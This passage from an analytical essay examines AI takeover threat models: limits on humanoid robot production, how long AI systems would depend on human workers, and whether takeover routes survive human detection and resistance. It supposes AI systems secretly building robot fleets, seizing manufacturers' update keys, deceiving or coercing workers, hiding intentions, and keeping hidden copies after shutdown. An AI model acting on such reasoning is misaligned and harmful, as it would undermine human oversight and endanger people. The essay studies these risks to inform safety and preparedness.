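At about that level, manufacturers would run out of precision gearboxes. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint needs a gearbox, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. The typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's count uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any.

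The supply of reducers limits how many robots can be built, but it can grow. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese firms are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand for robots surged. Other parts would then run short. Current supplies of torque sensors and joint position sensors would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more, so fewer could be built from the same supply.

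How much a ceiling matters depends on how fast output was growing towards it:

| Output doubles every | Time from 16,000 to 500,000 a year | Time to 1 million | Time to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 3 years | 4.6 years |
| 9 months | 3.7 years | 4.5 years | 7 years |
| 12 months | 5 years | 6 years | 9.3 years |

If the gear estimate were off by a factor of two, the date would therefore change by only one doubling time. A shortage that gear makers needed three years to fix would matter much more.

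Building the factories also takes time. With unlimited money, builders in China could probably finish a robot factory in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting a car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 people to build them, and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. They base the floor space partly on one American robot maker's production target for its plant, which currently makes a small fraction of that number, but the figure is close to what car factories achieve.

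They then imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because the machines have suddenly become very useful. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible if gear production grows aggressively, and think anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. Past surges in demand, such as the one for American aircraft in the Second World War, suggested a higher range of 10 to 30 million, but those cases don't show which robot parts would run short.

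In *AI 2027*, factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. That is more than Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids, and two years earlier, though the comparison isn't exact because *AI 2027* counts robots of all kinds. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. *AI 2027* assumes that superhuman AI directs every worker and supplier. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much good direction can achieve, which is also the uncertain factor in the first stage. An AI system could find a better factory layout in an afternoon, but a gear plant would still need grinding machines, which someone would have to make first.

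### Permits, materials and customers

A factory can wait years for permission before construction starts. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI removes this delay completely, which would depend on politics as much as engineering. But in his basic model, if new buildings took about four years to complete, the doubling time would rise only from about eleven months to about a year and a half.

Governments could also ban the factories. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a ban would have to hold almost everywhere, because a country that allowed the factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a Forethought interview about the series, he adds that competition would make it hard for countries to keep holding back. This is a reasonable argument that growth would happen somewhere, but a country that allowed the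 factories would still need suppliers, and a few other countries may control the machines or materials it lacks.

Raw materials seem a smaller obstacle than energy. Mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so growth would hardly slow even if metals became much more expensive. But Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Switching to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time from about eleven months to roughly a year and a half. The solar estimate assumes four hours of battery storage, which a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out would be far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic.

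Another commenter thought that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to hold back growth, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. I think the commenter has the better case, because a shortage of one part can stop the assembly line even if that part is a small share of the cost, as with the reducers. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the same idea in a model of "weak links", in which every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output.

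Binder replies to the weak-link argument that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. People can retrain, at least for some jobs, but that doesn't relieve a shortage of parts such as gearboxes.

Weak demand may limit robot production before anything else does. Denain and Rivière report that most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Anthropic's finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks also suggests that demand is weak. The six-month trend could therefore stall long before gears run short. Advocates can answer that their forecasts begin only once robots are good enough to create enormous demand. But gear makers invest according to the orders they expect. If today's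 robots disappoint, suppliers will expand slowly, and the limit on production will still be low when better robots arrive.

Demand might also limit growth. A commenter on the first part of the series asked, "Who is buying a car every other day?" and argued that as long as humans keep control, growth can't outrun what they want. Others replied that rulers could put any amount of production into an arms race. The commenter considered this a special case, but military rivalry has driven several of the fastest expansions on record, including the wartime ones that Denain and Rivière used.

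### Whose robots would they be?

Most of these researchers worry at least as much about states as about AI systems. In their scenarios about states, people still own the factories and decide what they make. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival. He also fears that governments with automated industries and armies would no longer need their citizens. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

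An AI system doesn't gain durable control of robots just because their number grows quickly under an owner's direction. It durably controls only the robots it could keep and use if their owners tried to take them back. If it couldn't keep any, it would durably control none, even if the number of robots doubled every year. A company might have ten million robots that follow an AI system's instructions and still be able to stop them by withdrawing its permission, replacing the software or cutting the power.

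An AI system could try to build up its own robot fleet in secret. Suppose it had a hidden site with 1% as many robots as everyone else, and doubled them every six months while everyone else took a year. The hidden fleet would need more than six and a half years to catch up. During that time it would also have to buy reducers, which few firms make, and compete for them with legitimate customers who want the entire supply. A secret factory that made all its own parts would avoid this problem, but it would need nearly the whole industrial network from the start.

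Growth does make a loss of control more dangerous. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. If an AI system seized the update keys of a large manufacturer, raising *s* from zero to one-tenth, it would gain 1,600 robots out of 16,000, or a million out of ten million. Full automation would also remove the factory workers who might refuse an order or notice that some of the output was being sent to the wrong address.

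Competition could weaken the owner's position further. A firm that stops its machines for a week of inspections falls behind one that doesn't, and managers who no longer understand their own factories may hesitate to interfere with them. Owners could keep the legal title to every mine, gear plant and robot but lose any practical means of stopping them. This could happen whether the industry doubled every year or every five years, though slower growth would give owners more time to notice.

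## How long would AI systems depend on human workers?

Robot factories that run without people are still a forecast. For now, AI systems depend on people to look after power stations, cooling pumps and chip factories, and those people could stop doing so. Researchers disagree about how much protection this dependence gives, and their estimates of how long it will last differ by decades.

### What would have to keep running

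In January 2026, people were arguing about whether AI had already reached "artificial general intelligence", a term Cotra tries to avoid because it is so vague. She proposed a clearer milestone called self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself if every human died.

Keeping AI systems running takes many kinds of physical work. They need constant electricity, so people or machines must supply fuel, repair turbines and clear fallen trees from power lines. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and servers soon shut down if the pumps and fans that cool them fail. Pumps wear out, so people or machines must also make new bearings and seals. The chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts.

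The AI systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects these gains to run out. The systems would then have to run the whole supply chain, from quartz mines to new data centres and power plants. The lithography machines that print circuits on silicon wafers would wear out, and so would the robots that kept the chain running. Over longer periods, the systems would have to replace scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for solar storms that can damage a grid.

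No industry today is close to running without human workers. Planned Obsolescence gives farming as an example. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would sit idle and the harvest would be zero, as it would have been in the year 1000.

The parts of the system would fail at very different speeds, though. Without people, most power grids would probably collapse within days or weeks. But if chips failed at random after six years on average, half of them would still work after

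6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.2 years

An AI system with its own solar panels, some capable robots and many abandoned computers might therefore have years to learn how to make chips. But it would need the panels and robots from the start, and today's robots are poor at the repairs required.

Cotra's milestone depends on where people have installed AI as well as on what it can do. A system capable of running a power station would still lose its electricity if humans had kept that job and then died with no robots there to take over. She doubts that any of the usual obstacles would delay the AI industry's use of new abilities by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, face few regulations, and could buy or replace a supplier that moved too slowly.

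### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In their debate, Lee called 20 years the earliest plausible timeline. He put the chance of it happening by then below 10%, his median estimate at 50 years, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20%.

Cotra is confident in large part because she expects AI to speed up AI research. Planned Obsolescence predicts that within a couple of years AI systems will be just capable of continuing that research without people, and that a couple of years later they could matter more to it than human researchers do. Progress would then accelerate, and within about another year human involvement would only slow the research down. The resulting systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. The main remaining task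 would then be to build and deploy enough robots.

Lee's doubts are mostly about that remaining job. Starship's delivery robot is a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour, and even that has spread much more slowly than he expected. Waymo also had to improve its software. Ten years ago its driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build them in large numbers and get permission to run them. Lee expects a similar wait of 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities and a world with 100 million or a billion of them.

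Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and that control software probably limits these robots more than their bodies do. Better AI could then make existing robots useful, and what would matter is how many there were. She asked Lee whether he would trust the trend if production doubled every year and everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. At that rate, an industry that made 10,000 robots this year would make about 10 million ten years from now, bringing the total to about 20 million.

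That might be enough for Cotra, who talks about an AI civilisation with millions of robot bodies, but it's far below Lee's figure. So Cotra and Lee could agree about the trend and still disagree about the date. The present trend is also weak evidence because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, though Denain and Rivière give it some weight.

Lee accepted that costs fall fairly predictably once mass production starts, but he was more worried about repairs. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will want to buy it.

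He had made a broader version of this argument in 2014. As Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarises it, robots that could build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be so complicated that they would need more robots to service them, and so on endlessly. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells, which are relatively simple and copy themselves.

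Simple arithmetic shows when this regress matters. Suppose that keeping one robot working takes a fraction *x* of another robot's time, including the time spent making spare parts. For each robot doing other work, the fleet then needs

1 + x + x² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − x) robots

If upkeep takes a tenth of a robot's time, the fleet needs about 1.1 robots for each one doing other work, and if it takes half, the fleet needs two. If it takes all of a robot's time or more, no fleet can keep itself going, however large. So an endless chain of robots repairing robots is no obstacle in itself, and Lee's newer point about elbow motors is the better argument. This calculation assumes that robots can do every repair. If even one part could be replaced only by a person, the whole fleet would eventually stop.

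### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is not written down.

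In a discussion on Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, he added that some workers couldn't put what they know into words. Other knowledge is scattered across a company. An AI system could ask the staff for it, but they would probably notice if a stranger kept asking oddly specific questions.

Cotra had two answers. Companies might train AI on the work itself because automating it would be profitable, or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that automating these workers would be so profitable. A factory would save their wages, but he doubted that its machines would run much faster without the workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained people already makes it hard to build chip factories in America. Cotra agreed that the profit would come from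 building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can easily supply.

The incentives support Cotra's view on this point. AI also has an advantage over apprentices, because once one copy learns to look after a machine, developers can give every other copy the same skill.

Trial and error is a weaker answer. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so twenty attempts, each depending on the previous result, would take five years. Running many attempts at once would help, but only if the factory had enough machines. Similarly, Lee argues in Understanding AI that a million AI systems could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flew. A reader objected that engineers build new skyscrapers without first seeing prototypes collapse. They can do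 this because they have good records of earlier buildings. A factory lacks such records when its best knowledge is in people's heads.

Lee's thought experiment also removes the experts before anyone has learned from them. Cotra expects that learning to happen while the experts are alive and their employers are paying for it. Lee granted that by then some AI might have all the information the others needed. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI system that loses its human experts early, but much less of one if companies have already spent ten years automating their factories.

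### The last one per cent

Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person doing the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it only needs someone to put a box of parts beside it. An owner who can hire that person has little reason to buy a humanoid.

Collier also raised the problem that, while automating a chip factory might be very profitable, AI depends on thousands of small suppliers whose work would be less profitable to automate. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would solve this. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but models trained on a very wide range of text became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. If physical skills develop the same way, nobody will have to design a special machine for each small supplier.

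Lee's argument is about what owners will buy, while Cotra's milestone is about what machines could do without people. An owner might keep paying a person to carry boxes if a robot that could do the job cost five times as much. If all the people died, the extra cost wouldn't matter, but the robot would need to have been built already and be near the boxes. Cheap human labour can therefore delay self-sufficiency even after robots have the necessary skills.

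Cotra thinks a superintelligent system might not have to depend on today's kinds of robots. It might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so skip most of heavy industry. Lee agreed that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thought it might take decades. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, he said, but nobody knows how to build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Steel and plastic also don't heal themselves the way a cut finger does.

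Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would want to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle was knowledge or only cost. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later. Lee would watch the number of robots, their price and how easy they are to repair. He thinks that plenty of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

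Cotra would count any automation of chip and power production, including by specialised machines, as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would look mainly for humanoid robots that can replace a worker entirely, because rapid progress without them would suggest that people still had an essential role.

### People with cameras and earpieces

AI systems would need far fewer skilled workers if they could tell unskilled ones what to do. Trenton Bricken, an AI researcher quoted in Futurism, called people directed this way "human meat robots". Cotra asked Lee whether about a thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough to do the physical work that machines can't.

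Lee expected this stage to come well before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the remaining work. Lee still didn't believe that thousands of people would be enough, though he wasn't sure whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Some of the gap comes from how completely each of them expects machines to take over. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Take 50 million as an example:

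| Share of the work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50 million |
| 90% | 5 million |
| 99% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 |

Cotra's figure of thousands therefore requires roughly 99.99% automation. Waymo's engineers struggled to get from 99% to 99.99% in just one job, driving, although a share of driving situations isn't quite comparable to a share of all work.

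Lee's number rises further because the work is spread across many places. The table assumes that the remaining work can be shared out evenly, with nobody idle. But a mine that needs a person for ten minutes a day in Chile still needs someone in Chile. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so a thousand sites would need 5,000 people and a million sites five million. Lee's examples include loggers, workers who climb telephone poles to replace cables, and others who crawl under floors to connect them. These jobs are in too many places for one small group to do.

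An AI economy could be smaller than the human one because it wouldn't need clothes shops or cinemas. This partly supports Cotra's view, but the economy's human workers would still need food, houses and medicine. A few thousand people could live on stored food for years, but tens of millions would need farms, hospitals and schools, and people to run them. An AI system that depended on that many workers would therefore have to keep a whole society going.

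The instructions an AI system gives workers through earpieces are also limited by what the system knows. If only a technician in Taiwan knew how to stop a certain fault, neither the AI system nor the new worker would know what to do.

Nobody has yet counted these jobs carefully. Cotra wants researchers to map AI production from mines to data centres and track how many people could die without affecting it. How many workers are still needed matters for the risk of a takeover, because an AI system that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might get by with willing helpers and people it had coerced.

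### Does dependence protect people?

AI Impacts and other critics of sudden takeover scenarios argue that an AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and, later, its chips.

An AI system could learn the necessary skills first. AI Impacts replies that it would have to test those skills or risk its future on work it had never done, and that people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own power grid. This reply looks weak if Cotra is right about the incentives, because companies would want AI to make chips and run power stations, so they would pay for the tests and probably announce the results.

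Even then, Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are. Nobody can test the whole economy without people the way a company can test a factory without its staff for a week. An AI system that had to be sure of surviving would therefore have good reason to wait until well after it first seemed able to do without people.

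An AI system might lose little by waiting if people were already building what it needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a "sudden robot coup" to 80,000 Hours, in which the United States and China each build a vast army of autonomous robots to compete with the other, both are pleased with the results, and then the robots take over. In this scenario the AI doesn't have to hide a factory or survive without an industry, because governments have already provided the machines.

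An AI system could also prepare on a small scale to keep running without people. A reader of AI Impacts suggested considering how someone with the influence of a finance chief at a medium-sized technology company could help it do so. Such a person could probably buy solar panels and spare chips without attracting much attention. These might keep a few copies of the AI running, but they wouldn't replace the chip industry.

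AI systems could also keep the people they need alive and working, by force or persuasion, until machines could replace them. AI Impacts objects that these people are spread all over the world and would all have to cooperate, which is much harder to arrange than winning over a chosen few. This is a good objection as long as AI needs tens of millions of people with particular skills, but it would be much weaker if AI needed only 5,000 people who could follow instructions, since that is about one person in 1.6 million.

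Dependence on human workers affects the risks of extinction and loss of control differently. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three cases. An AI system could kill everyone, and itself, without any robots. It could also rule without robots by enslaving people. It would need a robot industry that can run without humans only to rule a world without people.

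The critics' argument about electricity and chips is therefore about extinction. An AI system that plans ahead would have a strong reason not to kill the people it depends on. That wouldn't protect people from a system that misjudged whether it was ready to do without them, or from one whose plans didn't depend on surviving. And if AI could wait until it no longer needed people, extinction might only come later. The coup Greenblatt describes and the reply about keeping people at work both concern control, which an AI system might hold for years while still relying on people for repairs.

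But workers who repair the pumps can also refuse to. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies all fail if the people in them leave, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. It focuses mainly on human leaders, who would no longer face this check on their power once machines did the work, but the same would be true of an AI system in charge.

Even now, workers' ability to stop AI systems by refusing to work is a weaker check than it sounds. Workers would have to act together, and a strike would hurt many of them, since the power station that supplies the servers may also supply the local hospital. Each newly automated job leaves fewer people whose refusal would matter, and owners have a reason to automate those jobs whether or not any AI system pushes them to.

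Governments could deliberately try to keep machines dependent on human workers. In the comments on one of his articles in Understanding AI, Lee says the right response to the danger is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. One reader went further and proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another preferred requiring repair robots to take orders only from an on-site operator, who could run up to ten at once. The first reader replied that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but can see how skilful its hands are.

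With 20 million robots, the ten-robot rule would require at least two million operators, far more than the thousands Cotra has in mind. A country that dropped the rule would save those operators' wages, which would put pressure on its rivals to drop it too.

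## Do the routes still work when people notice and resist?

An AI system could combine the routes by hiring people for legal work, tricking others into illegal work, hacking a few control systems and seizing some robots. Each route might make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a courier could deliver the part that a broken robot needs. But people would respond, and one response can block several routes at once.

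### Adding up the routes

A route is a chain of steps, and it fails if any step fails. Suppose a route has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the ones before it worked. The chance that the whole route works is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

The routes themselves are alternatives, so an AI system needs only one of them. With three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one works is

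1 − (1 − 0.26)³ ≈ 60%

Now suppose the three routes share one of their six steps, such as staying undetected, and that this step has only a 20% chance of working. Each route then has five steps of its own, and the total falls to

0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)³] ≈ 14%

Extra routes would push the total towards 20% but never past it.

These numbers are only illustrations, and multiplying them is right only if 80% is the chance of each step given that the earlier ones worked. People often estimate each step separately, which can make the whole chain look less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose the doubt is mostly about how capable AI will become, with an 80% chance of a system that can do all six steps and a 20% chance of one that can do none. Each step taken alone then has an 80% chance of working, and so does the whole chain.

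An AI system could also try again after a failure. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt works, and *d* the chance that people notice a failed attempt and prevent any more. If unnoticed failures cost nothing, the chance of eventual success is

s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × d]

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*s*) and people notice 50% of failures (*d*), the AI has about a 10% chance of succeeding before it is stopped. If people notice only one failure in twenty, that chance rises to 51%. Doubling *s* to 10% while keeping *d* at 50% would raise it only to 18%. People's alertness can therefore matter more than the AI's ability at any single attempt, though a different AI system might start again after the first is defeated.

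All the routes need servers that keep running and electricity to run them. Beyond that, they differ in what opponents could withhold and how much secrecy they require:

| Route | What people could withhold | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring people | Labour, bank accounts, leases | Little, if the work is legal |
| Deceiving or threatening people | Labour | High until the job is done |
| Hacking infrastructure | Network access, automatic control | High until the damage is done |
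| Seizing existing robots | Charging, parts, wireless connections | High before the seizure |
| Running robot factories | Power, parts, permits | Little, if owners want the factories |

Not all the routes require an AI system to hide its activity. In the *AI 2027* scenario, governments gave Agent-5 land knowing that it would run the factories, so it had to hide only its intentions. Intentions are easier to hide than large operations. Neighbours may notice a warehouse, and servers use a lot of power, but a factory uses the same amount of electricity whether an AI system means to run it for its owners or keep it for itself.

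### Killing everyone and keeping control

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to trace whole scenarios from start to finish. Vermeer says in Scientific American that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

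The study concluded that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors. It judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, although communities that isolated themselves would be a serious obstacle. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but deliberate heating with much stronger greenhouse gases could. The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three threats. Vermeer still considers extinction very hard to achieve, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable summarises the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems.

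The study's finding that extinction would be very hard to cause doesn't show that a takeover would also be very hard. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To gain durable control, an AI system wouldn't have to reach every remote island. It would need two of the four abilities that Vermeer's team listed: control over key physical systems, and a way to get human help or avoid opposition. Of the other two, it wouldn't need a goal of extinction, and it could do without self-sufficiency as long as enough people kept working.

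The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar complaint, and adds that past genocides show how little technology a ruler needs to kill a population that is already under control. That is true, but those rulers had many followers to carry out their orders, and an AI system without robots would need many followers too.

The opposite mistake is to treat any disaster as a step towards permanent defeat. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the event that starts the harm, its spread, the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. The 2026 attacks on American water utilities, for example, showed that hackers could start some harm, but provided very little evidence about whether it could spread from town to town and none about whether a country could fail to recover.

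Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a path without a disaster, in which people hand over one important decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. Delegation alone doesn't prove that this has happened, because people may still be able to replace the system. Proving it would require showing that people could no longer regain control by any means, including going to court, cutting the system's budget or turning off its power.

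### Does slow adoption limit an AI system's power?

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They placed AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they didn't mean AI was boring or unimportant.

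Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" mixes up capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, and physical leverage is one kind of power. A system can be extremely capable but have almost no power if people give it nothing to act on. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

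They later restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A long chain of causes lies between a better model and any effect on society. Many of the limits on an AI system's power, such as not owning a gearbox factory, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes four stages in the spread of AI: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast, and he expects the full effects to take decades. He cites estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

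Adoption can be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The newsletter cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Those numbers are now old, and AI agents have spread since. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that about 88% of organisations used AI, but that the share using agents was still below 10% in almost every business function. This fits slow adoption, but also the start of a fast rise, since few businesses had agents worth using when the essay appeared. Unreliability may explain some of the delay. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately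 from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the essay moves too quickly from gradual effects to continuity with earlier technologies. Effects may arrive gradually at first and still lead to something unlike electricity or the car. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI which improves itself would escape the limits outside it, but they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI did achieve such self-improvement.

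Slow adoption would hinder an AI system trying to build an industry much more than one trying to escape onto rented servers. It limits how many robots and automated factories exist, and so how many a system could seize. But a system can hack a water company that hasn't adopted AI. And to gain a first foothold, it needs only one careless owner to give it a bank account, even if a hundred hospitals refuse to let it near a patient.

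Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This would make it harder for an AI system to win loyal guards for its headquarters. It would matter less for recruiting strangers to do small jobs, because human handlers have already done that with modest sums of money.

A simulation offers some support for their emphasis on outside limits. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a superintelligent agent with weaker ones, with and without chokepoints. The superintelligent agent's advantage over one that acted at random was 77-fold in an open digital setting and 18-fold with chokepoints. In the physical setting, chokepoints reduced its advantage from 82-fold to 43-fold.

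Chokepoints helped, but less in the physical setting, and an agent with a 43-fold advantage is still hard to defeat. A real chokepoint, such as a bank's identity check, also stops working once somebody finds a way around it, whereas a programmer can make a simulated one impossible to avoid.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is separate from their argument about economics. They think people can control AI systems even if the systems have the wrong aims, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. But such control requires people to notice a problem, agree on what it is and act in time.

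### Officials in simulated crises

RAND has tested how people who advise governments might respond to an attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which 50 people played the American president's senior security advisers. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread around the world, and were taking control of factories.

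The players' first problem was not knowing whom to blame. If China had attacked, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for further moves, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, the players might want China in a coalition against them. If an AI system had escaped human control, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The American government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess could have turned it against a country whose help it needed.

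Players looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether anyone could coordinate shutting down so many. They would have needed help from the companies that made and operated the machines, including foreign companies. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches, since an intruder might already have tampered with the software. Players in one group added that they might not be able to trust the telephone network they would use to organise the shutdown.

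The exercise assumed that AI agents could spread so widely and take over factories, which is the part most in doubt. It is therefore evidence about officials' readiness and doesn't show that such an attack is possible. The players also had only two hours and no preparation, whereas a real government would have its staff to help. But the organisers eventually told the players who was responsible, and a real attacker might stay unidentified for much longer.

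*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar delay in a later series of exercises. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a simulated crisis in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed criteria for what counted as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

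Their governments had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The comparison is limited because FlowGPT had not escaped anyone's control. But a government that had given an AI system its own industrial zone would have even more to lose by admitting the mistake.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger.

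Sienicki and Sienicki express this last concern as a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and people's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Neither side has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate *G*, and the formula is only a way to organise the question. People may still be in control while the gap grows, if their safeguards have a comfortable margin, and they may be unsafe even when it stays constant, since it can have been too wide from the beginning.

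### Can people switch it off?

The harm from a slow response depends on how fast the threat is growing. If something doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a delay of *T* days. Suppose hostile software could double its number of hacked computers every day. That number would grow 128-fold during the week in which RAND's players didn't know whom to blame. A fleet of robots that doubled every year would grow by about 1.3% in the same week. Officials could therefore spend weeks confused about a robot factory without letting the threat grow much, but they would need to respond much faster to software spreading through hospitals and power companies.

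Software is also hard to remove completely. If an AI system had copies on 1,000 computers and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they would find them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

But a few surviving copies don't give a system durable control. Ten copies hidden on office computers can't run a power station after its staff have disconnected it from the network. The copies could start again by hiring or hacking, but people would now know what to look for, so *d* in the earlier formula would be higher.

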